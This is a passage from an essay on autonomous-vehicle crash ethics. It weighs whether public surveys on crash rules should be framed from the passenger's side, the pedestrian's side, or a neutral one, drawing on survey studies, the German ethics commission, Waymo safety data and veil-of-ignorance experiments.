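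Some pedestrians create danger too. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes software that takes responsibility into account when it distributes risk, partly to discourage people from running in front of AVs just because they know the cars will stop. But a camera can detect someone crossing on red without detecting their reason. The students and the marathon runners would look much alike. Kauppinen thinks near-future AVs will be unable to make such judgements, so he argues only for a default, which treats child passengers the same as adult owners and reckless pedestrians the same as careful ones.

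### Which pedestrians the argument protects

The pedestrian's claim may not depend on the rider's liability. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard describes a driverless car taking a passenger to hospital down a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. If the car stops, the passenger will die from the delay, and if it continues, it will crush the pedestrian. Woollard holds that it must stop. Her best explanation is that people's right not to have harm done to them is stronger than another person's claim to be saved. Kauppinen's principle would give little reason to stop, because the passenger may have had no reasonable alternative to the trip.

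Woollard agrees with Kauppinen that responsibility for risk matters but thinks its role is more complicated. It may matter partly because it affects whether people regard the user as the one who does harm when the car hits someone, which society has yet to settle. She also thinks the protection against being harmed applies to passengers when an AV puts itself in the way of someone else's crash to protect bystanders, because the vehicle being used encases them and carries them into danger.

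People who are not in the road may have the strongest claim to protection. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, argue that a car should not bring "uninvolved" people into a crash even to reduce the number of deaths. They define the term in two ways. The first covers people who would be unharmed if the car took no action. The second covers people who have not entered traffic, do not benefit from AVs and can reasonably expect to be safe where they are. Someone in a roadside café meets both definitions.

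A pedestrian on a crossing does not clearly count as uninvolved on either reading. Hübner and White point out that the pictures in surveys generally show people who are already on the road or stepping onto it, all of whom arguably count as involved. Among involved people, Hübner and White would minimise harm. Taken literally, the first reading could even favour the passenger in the usual one-against-one case, since the passenger will survive if the car stays on course. Researchers have therefore mostly tested the pedestrians for whom the argument from risk creation is weakest.

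Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) adopted a similar distinction. Under the ninth of its twenty rules, people involved in creating mobility risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". It also prohibits choosing victims by age, sex or physical or mental condition. The rules are non-binding recommendations, as the law firm Bird & Bird noted in *Guidance notes on automated driving published* (2017).

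Mayer and colleagues read the rule as protecting pedestrians from passengers, but its wording doesn't mention either group, and the commission did not define who is "non-involved". In its explanation, the commission also limited the rule by refusing to impose a duty on drivers or users to give up their own lives, and wrote that self-protection is "not per se subordinate" to protecting the innocent. If a car can save its passenger only by killing a bystander, it is very hard to respect both the ban on sacrificing the bystander and the refusal to demand the passenger's life. The commission accepts something like this in its eighth rule, where it holds that nobody can standardise a decision between one life and another or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. The document therefore gives good support for keeping AVs off the pavement, but much less for always sacrificing the passenger.

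### What riders accept and pedestrians do not

A person who dislikes an AV's crash rule can decline to ride in it, but a pedestrian has no such choice. Kauppinen connects this to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that people have a weaker complaint about a danger if they had a real opportunity to avoid it. Hübner and White use an older example from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley threatens five railway workers, whose employer has warned them about the danger and pays them extra for it. The other track has a picnicker on it, whom the mayor has invited and assured of safety. Thomson thinks that if the mayor controls the trolley, he must spare the picnicker, even though the five workers will die.

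AV riders resemble those workers only in part. The workers knew what they were accepting and received compensation. A rider who doesn't know how the car will behave in a crash has agreed to the journey but can hardly be said to have agreed to the rule. The German commission thought the public was entitled to clear information about these systems. Such disclosure would help, but not with children or with adults who have no other transport.

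Most people also spend time in both roles. In the online law journal Jotwell, a reviewer of the legal philosopher John Oberdiek's work on risk uses this point to argue against dividing the world into those who impose risks and those who suffer them. If the risks are mutual and nearly everyone benefits, a pedestrian who rode in an AV that morning has less reason to complain. The reviewer concedes that the objection is weaker for people who walk and never drive. They face danger from cars without imposing it in return, so the consent argument is strongest for them.

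This argument does bear on whom to ask. Riders can express a view by buying one car and rejecting another, and manufacturers have good reason to listen. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) casts doubt on whether firms will comply with an ethical limit that reduces their profits, because they base decisions on what consumers want. Pedestrians are not the customers, so a survey is one of the few ways for a manufacturer or legislator to hear from them. But a survey cannot obtain their consent, because respondents who imagine standing on a crossing cannot agree to a danger on behalf of the person who will actually be there. A majority of real pedestrians could not agree to it for the minority either.

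### The missing steel shell

A pedestrian has no airbag or crumple zone, and brings much less danger to the road than a car does because a pedestrian is lighter and slower. A car can therefore often reduce the risk to people outside by taking on a little more itself. In simulations reported in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a car that took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be subtracted from each other, but total risk in the scene also fell.

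Small decisions of this kind can add up. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) discusses a patent for an AV that adjusts its position in the lane when it has a large truck on one side and a small car on the other. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars. People in small cars, who are less protected, would therefore bear more of the risk, even though nobody had chosen them as victims.

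A European Commission expert group based a recommendation on the unequal danger that road users face. Its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), proposes comparing the harm each category of road user suffers with the time its members spend on the road. Suppose cyclists account for 4% of the hours people spend on the road and 12% of deaths, so that their share of the harm is three times their share of the time. If car crashes cause many of those deaths, policymakers could require manufacturers to show how their AVs will lower that ratio, for example by slowing near cyclists or giving them more space.

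The group presented the measure as a way to correct an inequality that human drivers had helped to create, and denied that it would mean "giving greater value to the safety of cyclists". It set three conditions: the car must be able to detect the people concerned reliably, there must be evidence that their ratio is high, and the change must not raise the total harm to any other category above its current level. The group did not prescribe an outcome for each dilemma. It treated a car's behaviour in a dilemma as acceptable by default if the car had followed these principles until then and nobody could reasonably have prevented the situation.

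This is the most practical argument for protecting pedestrians, and it applies to child passengers and robotaxi customers as well as owners because it does not depend on who is responsible. But it has little bearing on a choice between one passenger and one pedestrian. When a researcher tells respondents that the passenger will certainly die if the car swerves, the car's steel shell offers no protection, so the passenger and pedestrian are equally vulnerable. Physical protection could give respondents a reason to answer differently only if the survey described chances of injury instead of certain death.

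### Whom researchers have asked

The remaining argument, that a supposedly neutral survey already favours the passenger, is weak. It rests on Frank and colleagues' suspicion that onlookers answer like passengers because most of them use cars a lot, which their own data did little to support. It would be rash to correct for a bias of unknown size that may not exist.

The evidence is better that research has neglected the pedestrian's perspective. Mayer and colleagues observed in 2021 that most studies had asked only passengers and observers, which they called a "narrowed perspective", although pedestrians are the largest group of road users without a motor. Official bodies can have a similar gap. The German commission's fourteen members included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen and the president of the country's main automobile club, but the commission listed no member as holding a post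 at an organisation for pedestrians or cyclists.

Even so, that commission used working groups, plenary meetings and expert hearings to write a rule protecting uninvolved people. It didn't need a survey asking people to imagine being pedestrians. A good argument for protecting pedestrians can persuade a legislature directly.

### Whether a tilted question can support the rule

This leads to the main objection to a pedestrian-protective framing, which is that officials could count the same argument twice. Suppose they accept Kauppinen's argument, put every respondent in the pedestrian's role because of it, and then announce that the public agrees. The argument was their reason for the rule, and it also helped produce the majority they cite as a second reason.

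The choice of role alone can create a majority, as it did among the hurried participants in Frank and colleagues' laboratory study. An official who knew this could choose the role most likely to produce support for the rule they wanted.

A survey result is evidence of public support only if it would probably have been different without that support. If a balanced question would produce a pedestrian-protective majority 90% of the time when the public favours such a rule and 30% of the time when it doesn't, a majority triples the odds that the public favours the rule. If wording that favours the pedestrian raises that 30% to 80%, the same majority multiplies the odds by only 1.125, so officials learn almost nothing from it, even if every respondent was sincere.

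Answers that go against the interests of the assigned role are much more informative. Most of Mayer and colleagues' participants in the passenger's role accepted their own death to save two pedestrians, which is stronger support for protecting pedestrians than any majority from the pedestrian's role could be. The pedestrian's role is better suited to finding the limits of such a rule. Kauppinen gives liability priority over numbers, at least as a presumption, so a strict version of his view might require the car to endanger five passengers to spare one pedestrian. Most of Mayer and colleagues' participants in the pedestrian's role rejected that result, even though they had a selfish reason to welcome it. However, they were imagining themselves in the road and not in a park.

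The best reply to the objection is that correcting an imbalance differs from creating one. If a survey has too few young people, researchers give more weight to the answers of those it does have, and this isn't seen as favouring the young. Suppose a survey put 80% of its respondents in the passenger's role and 20% in the pedestrian's, and they sacrificed the pedestrians as often as Frank and colleagues' hurried participants did, which was 54.9% of the time in the passenger's role and 32.1% in the pedestrian's. Overall, 50.3% would sacrifice the pedestrians. Giving the two roles equal weight would lower the figure to 43.5%, so sacrificing the pedestrians would no longer be the majority choice. Asking only from the pedestrian's side would lower it to 32.1%, which would overcorrect and bias the result in the pedestrians' favour.

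The reply succeeds when researchers can show that a group or role is missing, decide what a balanced survey would look like before they see any answers, and stop once they reach that balance. The European expert group's proposal meets this standard because it starts from a measured disparity and aims for equal protection. Researchers still have to judge what counts as balanced. They could give each role equal weight, but someone could argue for weights based on hours spent walking and riding, or on the number of people in danger.

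The correction should also address the specific flaw in the evidence. If a sample contains too many motorists, researchers should recruit more people who rarely use cars, because asking motorists to imagine being pedestrians doesn't change who is in the sample. If earlier studies left out the pedestrian's role, researchers should include it alongside the others in new studies and report the results for each role separately. Either change would bring pedestrians' interests into the evidence without requiring every respondent to answer as a pedestrian.

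## The case for asking from the passenger's side

A crash rule protects nobody if people refuse to ride in the cars that follow it. This gives officials and manufacturers a practical reason to consult riders, even if passengers deserve no more protection than pedestrians. If self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers, a rule that keeps people out of them could lead to more deaths among pedestrians as well as passengers.

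### What people approve of and what they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* in 2016, described six online surveys of Americans. The researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each.

In Study 1 (182 people), 76% thought it more moral for an AV to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), their median rating for how AVs should behave was 85. Study 2 (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians from one to a hundred, and approval of the sacrifice rose with the number. 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian. In Frank and colleagues' first study, about 70% chose the passenger's death when the choice was between one passenger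 and one pedestrian. It is unclear why the two results differ so much, but neither seems to reflect a settled public view.

The later studies compared moral approval with willingness to buy. In Study 3 (259 people), participants who imagined riding with a family member still rated the sacrifice as moral, though less so than those who imagined riding alone. Their median likelihood of buying was 50 out of 100 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians, and 19 for a car that would minimise casualties.

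In Study 4, 267 participants divided 100 points among several algorithms, one of which would kill its own passenger to save ten people. That algorithm received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy.

A law could in principle close this gap by requiring every car to follow the same rule. But in Study 5 (376 people), average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, even though participants gave the sacrifice itself a median moral rating of 70. In Study 6 (393 people), the median likelihood of buying an AV was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

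These ratings are not probabilities of buying a car, and nobody in 2015 could have bought a fully autonomous one. The same participants rated both the regulated and unregulated versions, which may have sharpened the contrast. Bonnefon and colleagues cautioned that the issue was very new to the public and that the opinions they measured might not last.

### How a life-saving rule could cost lives

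Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that regulation might be both necessary and counterproductive. The argument has six steps:

1. AVs kill and injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do.
2. The benefit grows as people travel more of their miles in AVs.
3. Some people will refuse to ride in a car that might sacrifice them.
4. A rule that sacrifices passengers therefore slows the spread of AVs.
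5. Choices between passengers and pedestrians are rare, so the rule itself saves few lives.
6. The slower spread costs more lives than the rule saves.

An example with invented numbers compares the lives saved by switching to AVs with those saved by changing their crash rule. Suppose human drivers would cause 10,000 deaths a year if they drove every mile in a country, and AVs that put passengers first would cause 2,000. A full switch to these AVs would save 8,000 lives a year. Suppose that, after the switch, a rule minimising total deaths would save another 40.

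If AVs drove half the miles, the passenger-first rule would result in 6,000 deaths a year (5,000 from human drivers and 1,000 from AVs). The harm-minimising rule would lower this to 5,980, provided nobody stopped riding in AVs. But every mile that returns to a human driver gives up some of the larger benefit of switching to AVs. If a full switch under the passenger-first rule saves *b* lives a year and the harm-minimising rule saves *r* more, the harm-minimising rule breaks even when it deters a fraction *r*/(*b* + *r*) of riders. Here that is 40/8,040, or about one rider in 200.

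If the rule saved ten times as many lives, the break-even point would be about one in 21 riders. If AVs were only 10% safer than human drivers and the rule still saved 40 lives, it would be one in 26. Even a rule that prevented every AV death would increase total deaths if it deterred more than a fifth of riders.

Even a temporary loss of riders can outweigh a rule's benefits for years. If the original rule put off 5% of riders for two years, about 360 more people would die in that time. After the riders returned, the rule would save 20 lives a year, so it would take about 18 years to offset those deaths.

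In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the policy institute RAND found that introducing AVs when they are only slightly better than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. This supports the claim that delay would lead to more deaths. But they studied waiting for better technology, and their result doesn't show that a crash rule would cause a delay.

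### The safety record in 2026

The first step of the argument was a prediction in 2015, and good evidence now supports it. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has published crash figures for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026. The company compares these figures with the crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

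| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes that injured a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Crashes that injured a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Crashes that injured a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| Airbag deployments in the vehicle itself, per million miles | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Crashes that injured anyone, per million miles | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo doesn't count injured passengers separately, so the airbag figure is the nearest available measure of danger to occupants, although airbags also deploy in empty cars. The comparison covers surface streets, not freeways, and the cars have driven too few miles to assess deaths on their own. Still, they appear to be much safer for people both inside and outside the car.

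The same figures give a rough limit on how much a different crash rule could achieve. Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes by replacing human drivers. If all seven pedestrian crashes had been dilemmas, and another rule would have prevented them without hurting any passengers, the total would have been 848. The rule would lose that gain if it put off 7/848 of riders, or about one in 120. Including the crashes that injured cyclists and motorcyclists would raise this threshold to about one in 36.

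This calculation counts minor and serious injuries alike and assumes that everyone who avoided a robotaxi would travel in a human-driven car, although some would take a train or stay at home. Even so, it suggests that a small loss of riders could outweigh the benefit of a better rule. It also suggests that opinion surveys can't determine whether this would happen, because a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

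### Whether the crash rule is what puts people off

Many people are wary of AVs. In a 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring association, 13% of drivers said they would trust the technology, up from 9% a year earlier, and 53% would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that comfort with fully automated robotaxis and private cars fell over those years among drivers who knew something about automation. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, and 73% of them were uneasy about driverless cars.

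None of this shows that crash rules keep people from using AVs. In the AAA Foundation survey, malfunction was the most common concern at every level of automation. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, makes the adoption argument but attributes distrust to how drivers see themselves. He argues that nearly all drivers think they are better than average, so they compare AVs with an idealised version of themselves. He also describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when stationary Waymo cars blocked dark intersections and drew critical news coverage, although none crashed. If Slotkin is right, changing the crash rule would do little to win over reluctant riders.

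Attitudes are also a poor guide to what people do. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of the company worsened during the year while more considered using it. Waymo says it carried nearly 150,000 riders in Dallas between February and early August 2026, before it opened the service to everyone. The evidence for the third step of the adoption argument, that people will refuse to ride because of the rule, therefore still comes mainly from hypothetical purchases.

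### What a carmaker owes its customer

Some arguments for protecting passengers do not depend on how many people ride. One is that a carmaker owes its customers special care because they have paid for the car and have to rely on its software when they cannot steer. Doctors similarly owe more to their patients than to strangers. But a doctor may not kill a stranger to get an organ for a patient, so a special duty doesn't automatically permit the carmaker to sacrifice someone else.

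The law may be stricter with a manufacturer than with a driver. The defence of necessity can excuse someone who causes proportionate harm to escape a serious danger they did not create. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) suggest in *The Ethical Knob* that it could protect a human driver who kills pedestrians to save their own life. A programmer is in no danger, so it is unclear whether the defence would apply. Contissa and colleagues doubt that any legal system would justify programming a car to kill several people to save one.

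Another argument is that saving the people inside a car is more certain than saving those outside it. Christoph von Hugo, a manager of driver assistance systems at Mercedes-Benz, made this argument at the 2016 Paris Motor Show. According to Slashdot's *When Mercedes-Benz Starts Selling Self-Driving Cars, It Will Prioritize Driver's Safety*, he said that a car could be sacrificed to spare others, but that nobody knows what would happen to them afterwards, "so you save the ones you know you can save".

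Von Hugo's argument is a good reason to take probabilities into account, but not to give passengers' lives extra weight. If swerving carries a 50% chance of killing the passenger and staying on course a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian, a car programmed to weigh both lives equally should swerve. The argument would favour the passenger only if the chances were reversed. Since a car's body and airbags protect its occupants, swerving will often carry the lower risk of death.

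The press soon treated von Hugo's remarks as company policy. Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune* that he had told the magazine *Car and Driver* that future Mercedes-Benz cars would save their occupants even if pedestrians died as a result. Mercedes then said that the magazine had misquoted him and left out some of his words. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* published a statement from Daimler, Mercedes's parent company, denying that it had made any decision in favour of occupants. Daimler said that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives, and that choosing one person over another would be illegal in Germany. It promised to follow the law and "what is deemed to be socially acceptable".

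Daimler's statement did not include the missing words, and *Car and Driver* told Jalopnik that nobody had notified it of an error. It remains unclear exactly what von Hugo said, but it would be wrong to cite the remark as Mercedes-Benz policy. In the same interview, he said that 99% of the company's engineering work went into preventing such situations.

### Letting each rider choose

Passengers might also claim a right to decide for themselves. Contissa and colleagues explore an "ethical knob", a control with three settings. The altruistic setting favours people outside the car, the egoistic setting favours its passengers, and the impartial setting counts everyone equally. Because the passenger whose life is at stake would make the choice, the defence of necessity might apply, as it can for a human driver, though the passenger could still have to pay damages.

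In a continuous version, the rider chooses a weight *x* between 0 and 1 for their own life, leaving 1 − *x* for the other person's. The car multiplies each person's weight by their chance of dying and chooses the action with the lower result. Suppose *x* is 0.6, so the rider's life counts 1.5 times as much as the pedestrian's. If swerving has a 50% chance of killing the rider and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian, the results are 0.30 and 0.36, and the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were 70%, the second result would be 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

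Extreme settings have much harsher consequences. Even when staying on course would certainly kill the pedestrian, the car stays on course if the rider's risk from swerving is above (1 − *x*)/*x*, where *x* is the setting. That threshold is 67% at a setting of 0.6, about 5% at 0.95 and about 1% at 0.99. Contissa and colleagues think that each legal system would have to decide how much selfishness to allow, and that insurers should charge more for selfish settings.

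People outside the car cannot choose its ethics setting. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović objects that their consent cannot be presumed. He can presume that a delivery driver agrees to bring him a pizza, but not that the driver agrees to be run over by his AV to keep it from crashing into a truck. Bracanović also opposes a state-imposed setting, partly because it would take a moral decision away from individuals.

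If riders could each choose their car's crash rule with a knob, nobody would need to survey them to find a single rule. Legislators would instead need to decide which settings to allow, and people outside the car have at least as much at stake in that decision as riders do.

### If everyone puts passengers first

Even riders might regret being able to choose their own settings. Bracanović describes a 2017 argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that personal settings create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off if all do so. They argue that people willing to sacrifice themselves would notice selfish riders taking advantage of them and would eventually switch to selfish settings too.

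In another invented example, a million people ride and walk equally often. Each year, 100 dilemmas arise in which either one passenger or two pedestrians must die.

| Your car | Everyone else's cars | Your yearly risk of dying, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger-first | Harm-minimising | 0 |
| Harm-minimising | Harm-minimising | 100 |
| Passenger-first | Passenger-first | 200 |
| Harm-minimising | Passenger-first | 300 |

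A passenger-first car lowers your risk by 100 in a million, whatever other people choose. But if everyone chooses one, your risk is twice what it would be if nobody did. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the government to require all AVs to minimise harm to everyone affected.

The argument that people have a selfish reason to support requiring all cars to minimise harm depends on how many people are at risk and how they travel. If each dilemma involved one pedestrian, 100 people a year would die whether cars minimised harm or put passengers first. Someone who rides as much as everyone else but walks a tenth as much would have a risk of about 20 in a million if all cars put passengers first, compared with 100 in a million if all cars minimised harm. That person would have no selfish reason to support the requirement.

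This example leaves out the option of driving an ordinary car, which the adoption argument includes. A government can ban passenger-first AVs, but people who dislike the remaining ones may drive themselves instead. Whether the ban saves lives then depends on the same break-even calculation as before.

### Which question to ask riders

When people say which car they would buy, they are predicting their own behaviour, which is different from judging what a car should do. Legislators who treated that prediction as a moral judgement would conclude that the public wants passenger-first cars, although 76% of Bonnefon and colleagues' first group thought sacrificing one passenger to save ten pedestrians was more moral. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik also found that the buying preference depends on the wording of the question.

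The adoption argument depends on a forecast of what customers will do, and putting respondents in the passenger's role doesn't provide one. Mayer and colleagues collected self-sacrificing answers from respondents in that role, but a manufacturer that relied on them might build a car its customers refused to buy. Researchers would learn more by telling some real customers about a car's crash rule and checking whether they booked fewer rides than other customers. They would need hundreds of thousands of people to detect a loss as small as one rider in 120.

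Such a test would suit robotaxis better than a question about buying a car, because a robotaxi customer decides whether to take one trip in a vehicle that someone else owns and programs. The person who accepted the service's terms may not be in the car, since Waymo lets teenagers in Nashville ride on accounts linked to a parent's.

People other than riders can also slow the spread of AVs. Bonnefon and colleagues listed avoiding public outrage separately from not discouraging buyers, and Daimler's quick denial suggests that the company took outrage seriously. If a passenger-first rule led a city to keep AVs off its streets, the lost miles would lead to as many deaths as if riders had stayed away. Anyone who wants AVs to spread quickly therefore has a reason to also ask pedestrians which rule they would tolerate.

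## The case for a wording that favours neither side

Riders and pedestrians both have a claim to be consulted about crash rules, and asking only one group gives the other a reason to reject the result. A neutral question would avoid this. It also seems fairer, because a person's place in an imagined crash does not affect which rule is right, and most people are sometimes in a car and sometimes on foot.

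Researchers have tried to make the question neutral by asking people to vote on a law, telling them they could be either a passenger or a pedestrian, hiding their role from them, and spreading the roles evenly across a sample. Each method removes an obvious bias toward one side, but it also involves an assumption about how much passengers and pedestrians should count, and that assumption can determine the result.

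### Asking people as voters

Zackova and Romportl (2018), in *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption*, surveyed 430 Czechs, half of them aged 25 or younger. In their scenario, an AV with one passenger is about to enter a tunnel on a narrow mountain road when a man steps out, slips and falls in front of it. The car can either run him over or hit the wall, killing its passenger. One group of respondents imagined sitting in the car and said what it should do. The other imagined voting in a referendum on how all AVs should respond in that situation.

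Among those sitting in the car, 73.3% (129 of 176) chose the pedestrian's death, as did 79.7% of the voters (149 of 187). These figures cover only the 363 people who also finished the survey's personality tests. If the wording made no difference, a gap of at least 6.4 points would still appear about 15% of the time. The data are compatible with voters being anywhere from 2 points less to 15 points more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian. A study would need about 700 people in each group to detect a 6.4-point gap reliably.

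The direction of the gap is also surprising, since self-protective bias should have made the people in the car less willing to die. Zackova and Romportl expected the gap to grow in a sample with more women, because 34.8% of women in the car chose their own death, against 21.5% of men. But weighting the sexes equally widens it only to 8.0 points.

They then ask whether society should use the first-person question, "leading to more pedestrian-protective cars", or the third-person one, which would lead to more passenger-protective cars. But a large majority under either wording would have the car run the man over, so their results don't present that choice.

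Frank and colleagues' American respondents mostly spared the pedestrian whichever role they took, so the scene or the country seems to have mattered more than viewpoint. One likely reason is that the man on the mountain road stepped out suddenly, which may have made the danger seem his own fault.

In both versions, each answer stated who would die, so nobody could vote to protect passengers without reading that this would kill the man on the road. But only the voters' options began with a label, that cars "should protect passengers" or "should protect pedestrians". The voters were also choosing a law for all cars, and their text called the vehicle "your car" at one point. Because the versions differed in several ways, even a clear difference between the groups' answers could not have been attributed to any one of them.

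Zackova and Romportl nevertheless recommend the voter's wording as "less biased" because sex and some personality traits were associated with the answers of people in the car but not with those of voters. Among people in the car, for instance, those who were more cooperative were more willing to die, while those who were more persistent or more conscientious were less willing.

These associations are weak. The team tested twelve traits, and even if none had any real effect, twelve independent tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one apparent link. None of the links they found would remain statistically significant after correcting for this. They also could not predict anyone's answer from personality, age, sex, education and driving experience together. The evidence on sex is a little better, but a direct comparison of the two versions, using the published counts, shows that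 a difference that large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time.

To call one wording less biased than another, a researcher needs some idea of the answer an unbiased wording would produce. Without that, even strong associations would not justify the word "biased". Similarly, if two bathroom scales disagree and nobody knows the person's true weight, at least one scale must be wrong, but there is no way to tell which.

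A lack of association with personality can't serve as that benchmark. Cooperative people may be more willing to sacrifice themselves because they sincerely believe it is right. And if a question were so confusing that everyone guessed, the answers would have no association with personality. Better benchmarks might be the answer people would give when well informed, the answer they would keep after changing places, or an average that counts everyone at risk equally. Choosing among these is a moral decision that has to come before the survey.

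### Telling people they could be either

Martin, Kusev and van Schaik have a different explanation for why people approve of cars that they wouldn't buy. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, they argue that Bonnefon and colleagues showed respondents only the passenger's side, although anyone who buys an AV becomes a pedestrian when they get out of it. They propose telling respondents that they could be either the passenger or a pedestrian, a wording they call full perspective-taking accessibility.

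They tested it in three experiments with 300 people each. In the first two, a self-driving car with one passenger was heading for ten pedestrians. Half the participants read a version that mentioned only the passenger's role. The others read that they could be the passenger "or you could be one of the 10 pedestrians", with a reminder beside each outcome that they could be among the dead. Some participants in each half read about a stranger instead of themselves.

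Participants then divided £50,000 between a car that would swerve, killing its passenger, and one that would stay on course, killing the pedestrians. The table shows how much more they would pay for the car that swerves.

| Person in the scenario | Passenger's role only | Two-role wording |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent, Experiment 1a | −£10,040 | £30,027 |
| The respondent, Experiment 1b | −£5,973 | £28,360 |
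| A stranger, Experiment 1a | £10,640 | £32,813 |
| A stranger, Experiment 1b | £11,307 | £30,813 |

In Experiment 1a, the average respondent's spending on the car that swerves rose from about £20,000 to £40,000, while spending on the other car fell from about £30,000 to £10,000. In Experiment 2, participants rated how willing they were to buy and ride in each car on a ten-point scale. When they read only about the passenger's role, they rated the car that swerves 1.09 points lower than the other car for willingness to buy. With the two-role wording, they rated it 2.86 points higher, and the results for riding were similar. Adding a family member to the scenario made no clear difference to either rating.

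This effect is large and appeared in all three experiments, but it doesn't show that people would adopt cars that might sacrifice them. Participants had to spend the whole £50,000, so those who wanted neither car couldn't say so. The adoption argument depends on whether people would use the car at all, but the results for buying and riding are differences between two ratings, which can be large even if both ratings are low.

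Martin, Kusev and van Schaik also argue that participants bought the car they judged more moral. When the scenario included the respondent, moral ratings statistically accounted for about half of the wording's effect on spending in Experiment 1a and about a third in Experiment 1b. But the same people gave both answers within minutes, so a wish to seem consistent could produce the same pattern.

The results for strangers are the most revealing because they suggest that the two-role wording does more than cancel the respondent's self-interest as a passenger. When a stranger was in the car, the wording still shifted the difference in spending between the two cars by about £22,000 in one experiment and £20,000 in the other, in favour of the car that swerves. It also changed moral ratings by about as much when the passenger was a stranger as when it was the respondent.

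The wording must therefore have some further effect, perhaps by drawing attention to the pedestrians as individuals. That might be a fair correction to a text that presents them as obstacles. But the experiments included no version written only from the pedestrian's side, so they can't show whether the two-role wording falls in the middle or leans towards pedestrians.

The text also doesn't tell respondents how likely they are to be in each role. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik describe a 50% chance of being the passenger and a 50% chance of being a pedestrian, but a respondent who noticed that the scene contained eleven people could just as reasonably assume a one in eleven chance of being the passenger.

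### Choosing without knowing who you are

Philosophers and economists worked on this problem long before AVs. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi argued that an impartial person would choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected, and would therefore pick the rule with the best average outcome. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing their society's principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position or even the odds of occupying each one. Rawls thought they would choose whatever was best for the worst-off, a rule known as maximin.

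Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested a version of the veil of ignorance close to Harsanyi's in seven experiments with 6,261 people. Their self-driving car scenario had one passenger and nine pedestrians. Participants read that they had a one in ten chance of dying if the law required the car to swerve, and a nine in ten chance if it required the car to stay on course. The researchers told them to answer purely from self-interest.

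Participants then judged an ordinary version of the dilemma, with no veil, while a control group judged only that version. Those who had first reasoned behind the veil were afterwards more likely to favour the policy that saved the greater number. Huang and colleagues found the same effect for a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and a real donation to charity. They concluded that the effect did not come merely from sticking to an earlier answer, thinking about probabilities or taking another person's perspective.

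In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman (2022) argue that these findings support consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, in which the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. The choices people made behind the veil provide little support, because almost anyone would prefer a 10% chance of dying to a 90% chance. The answers people gave later are better evidence, but they show that people found an argument persuasive after working through it. A legislator who wanted to know what the public already thought would learn more from the control group.

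Martin, Kusev and colleagues, who developed the two-role wording, object that Huang and colleagues did not give participants even odds, since each had a nine in ten chance of belonging to the majority. In their 2021 review, *Moral Decision Making*, they contend that only their own method avoids triggering self-interest and preferences about risk. They are right about self-interest. *Effects of perspective switching and utilitarian thinking on moral judgments* reports that students were more supportive of saving the majority when they belonged to it than when they were in the minority or outside the dilemma.

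Harsanyi's method relies on self-interest by design. If people don't know which life is theirs, they can look after themselves only by looking after everyone equally. Their risk preferences don't affect the choice, because the only possible outcomes are living and dying, and anyone who wants to live will take the lower chance of death, however cautious or bold they are.

### How the assumed odds decide the result

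The disagreement is about what a neutral wording should make equal. Let *q* be the chance that the chooser turns out to be a passenger. If the crash will certainly kill everyone on one side, the chooser dies with probability *q* under a pedestrian-protective rule and 1 − *q* under a passenger-protective rule. A self-interested chooser therefore wants the pedestrian-protective rule when *q* is below one half and the passenger-protective rule when it is above.

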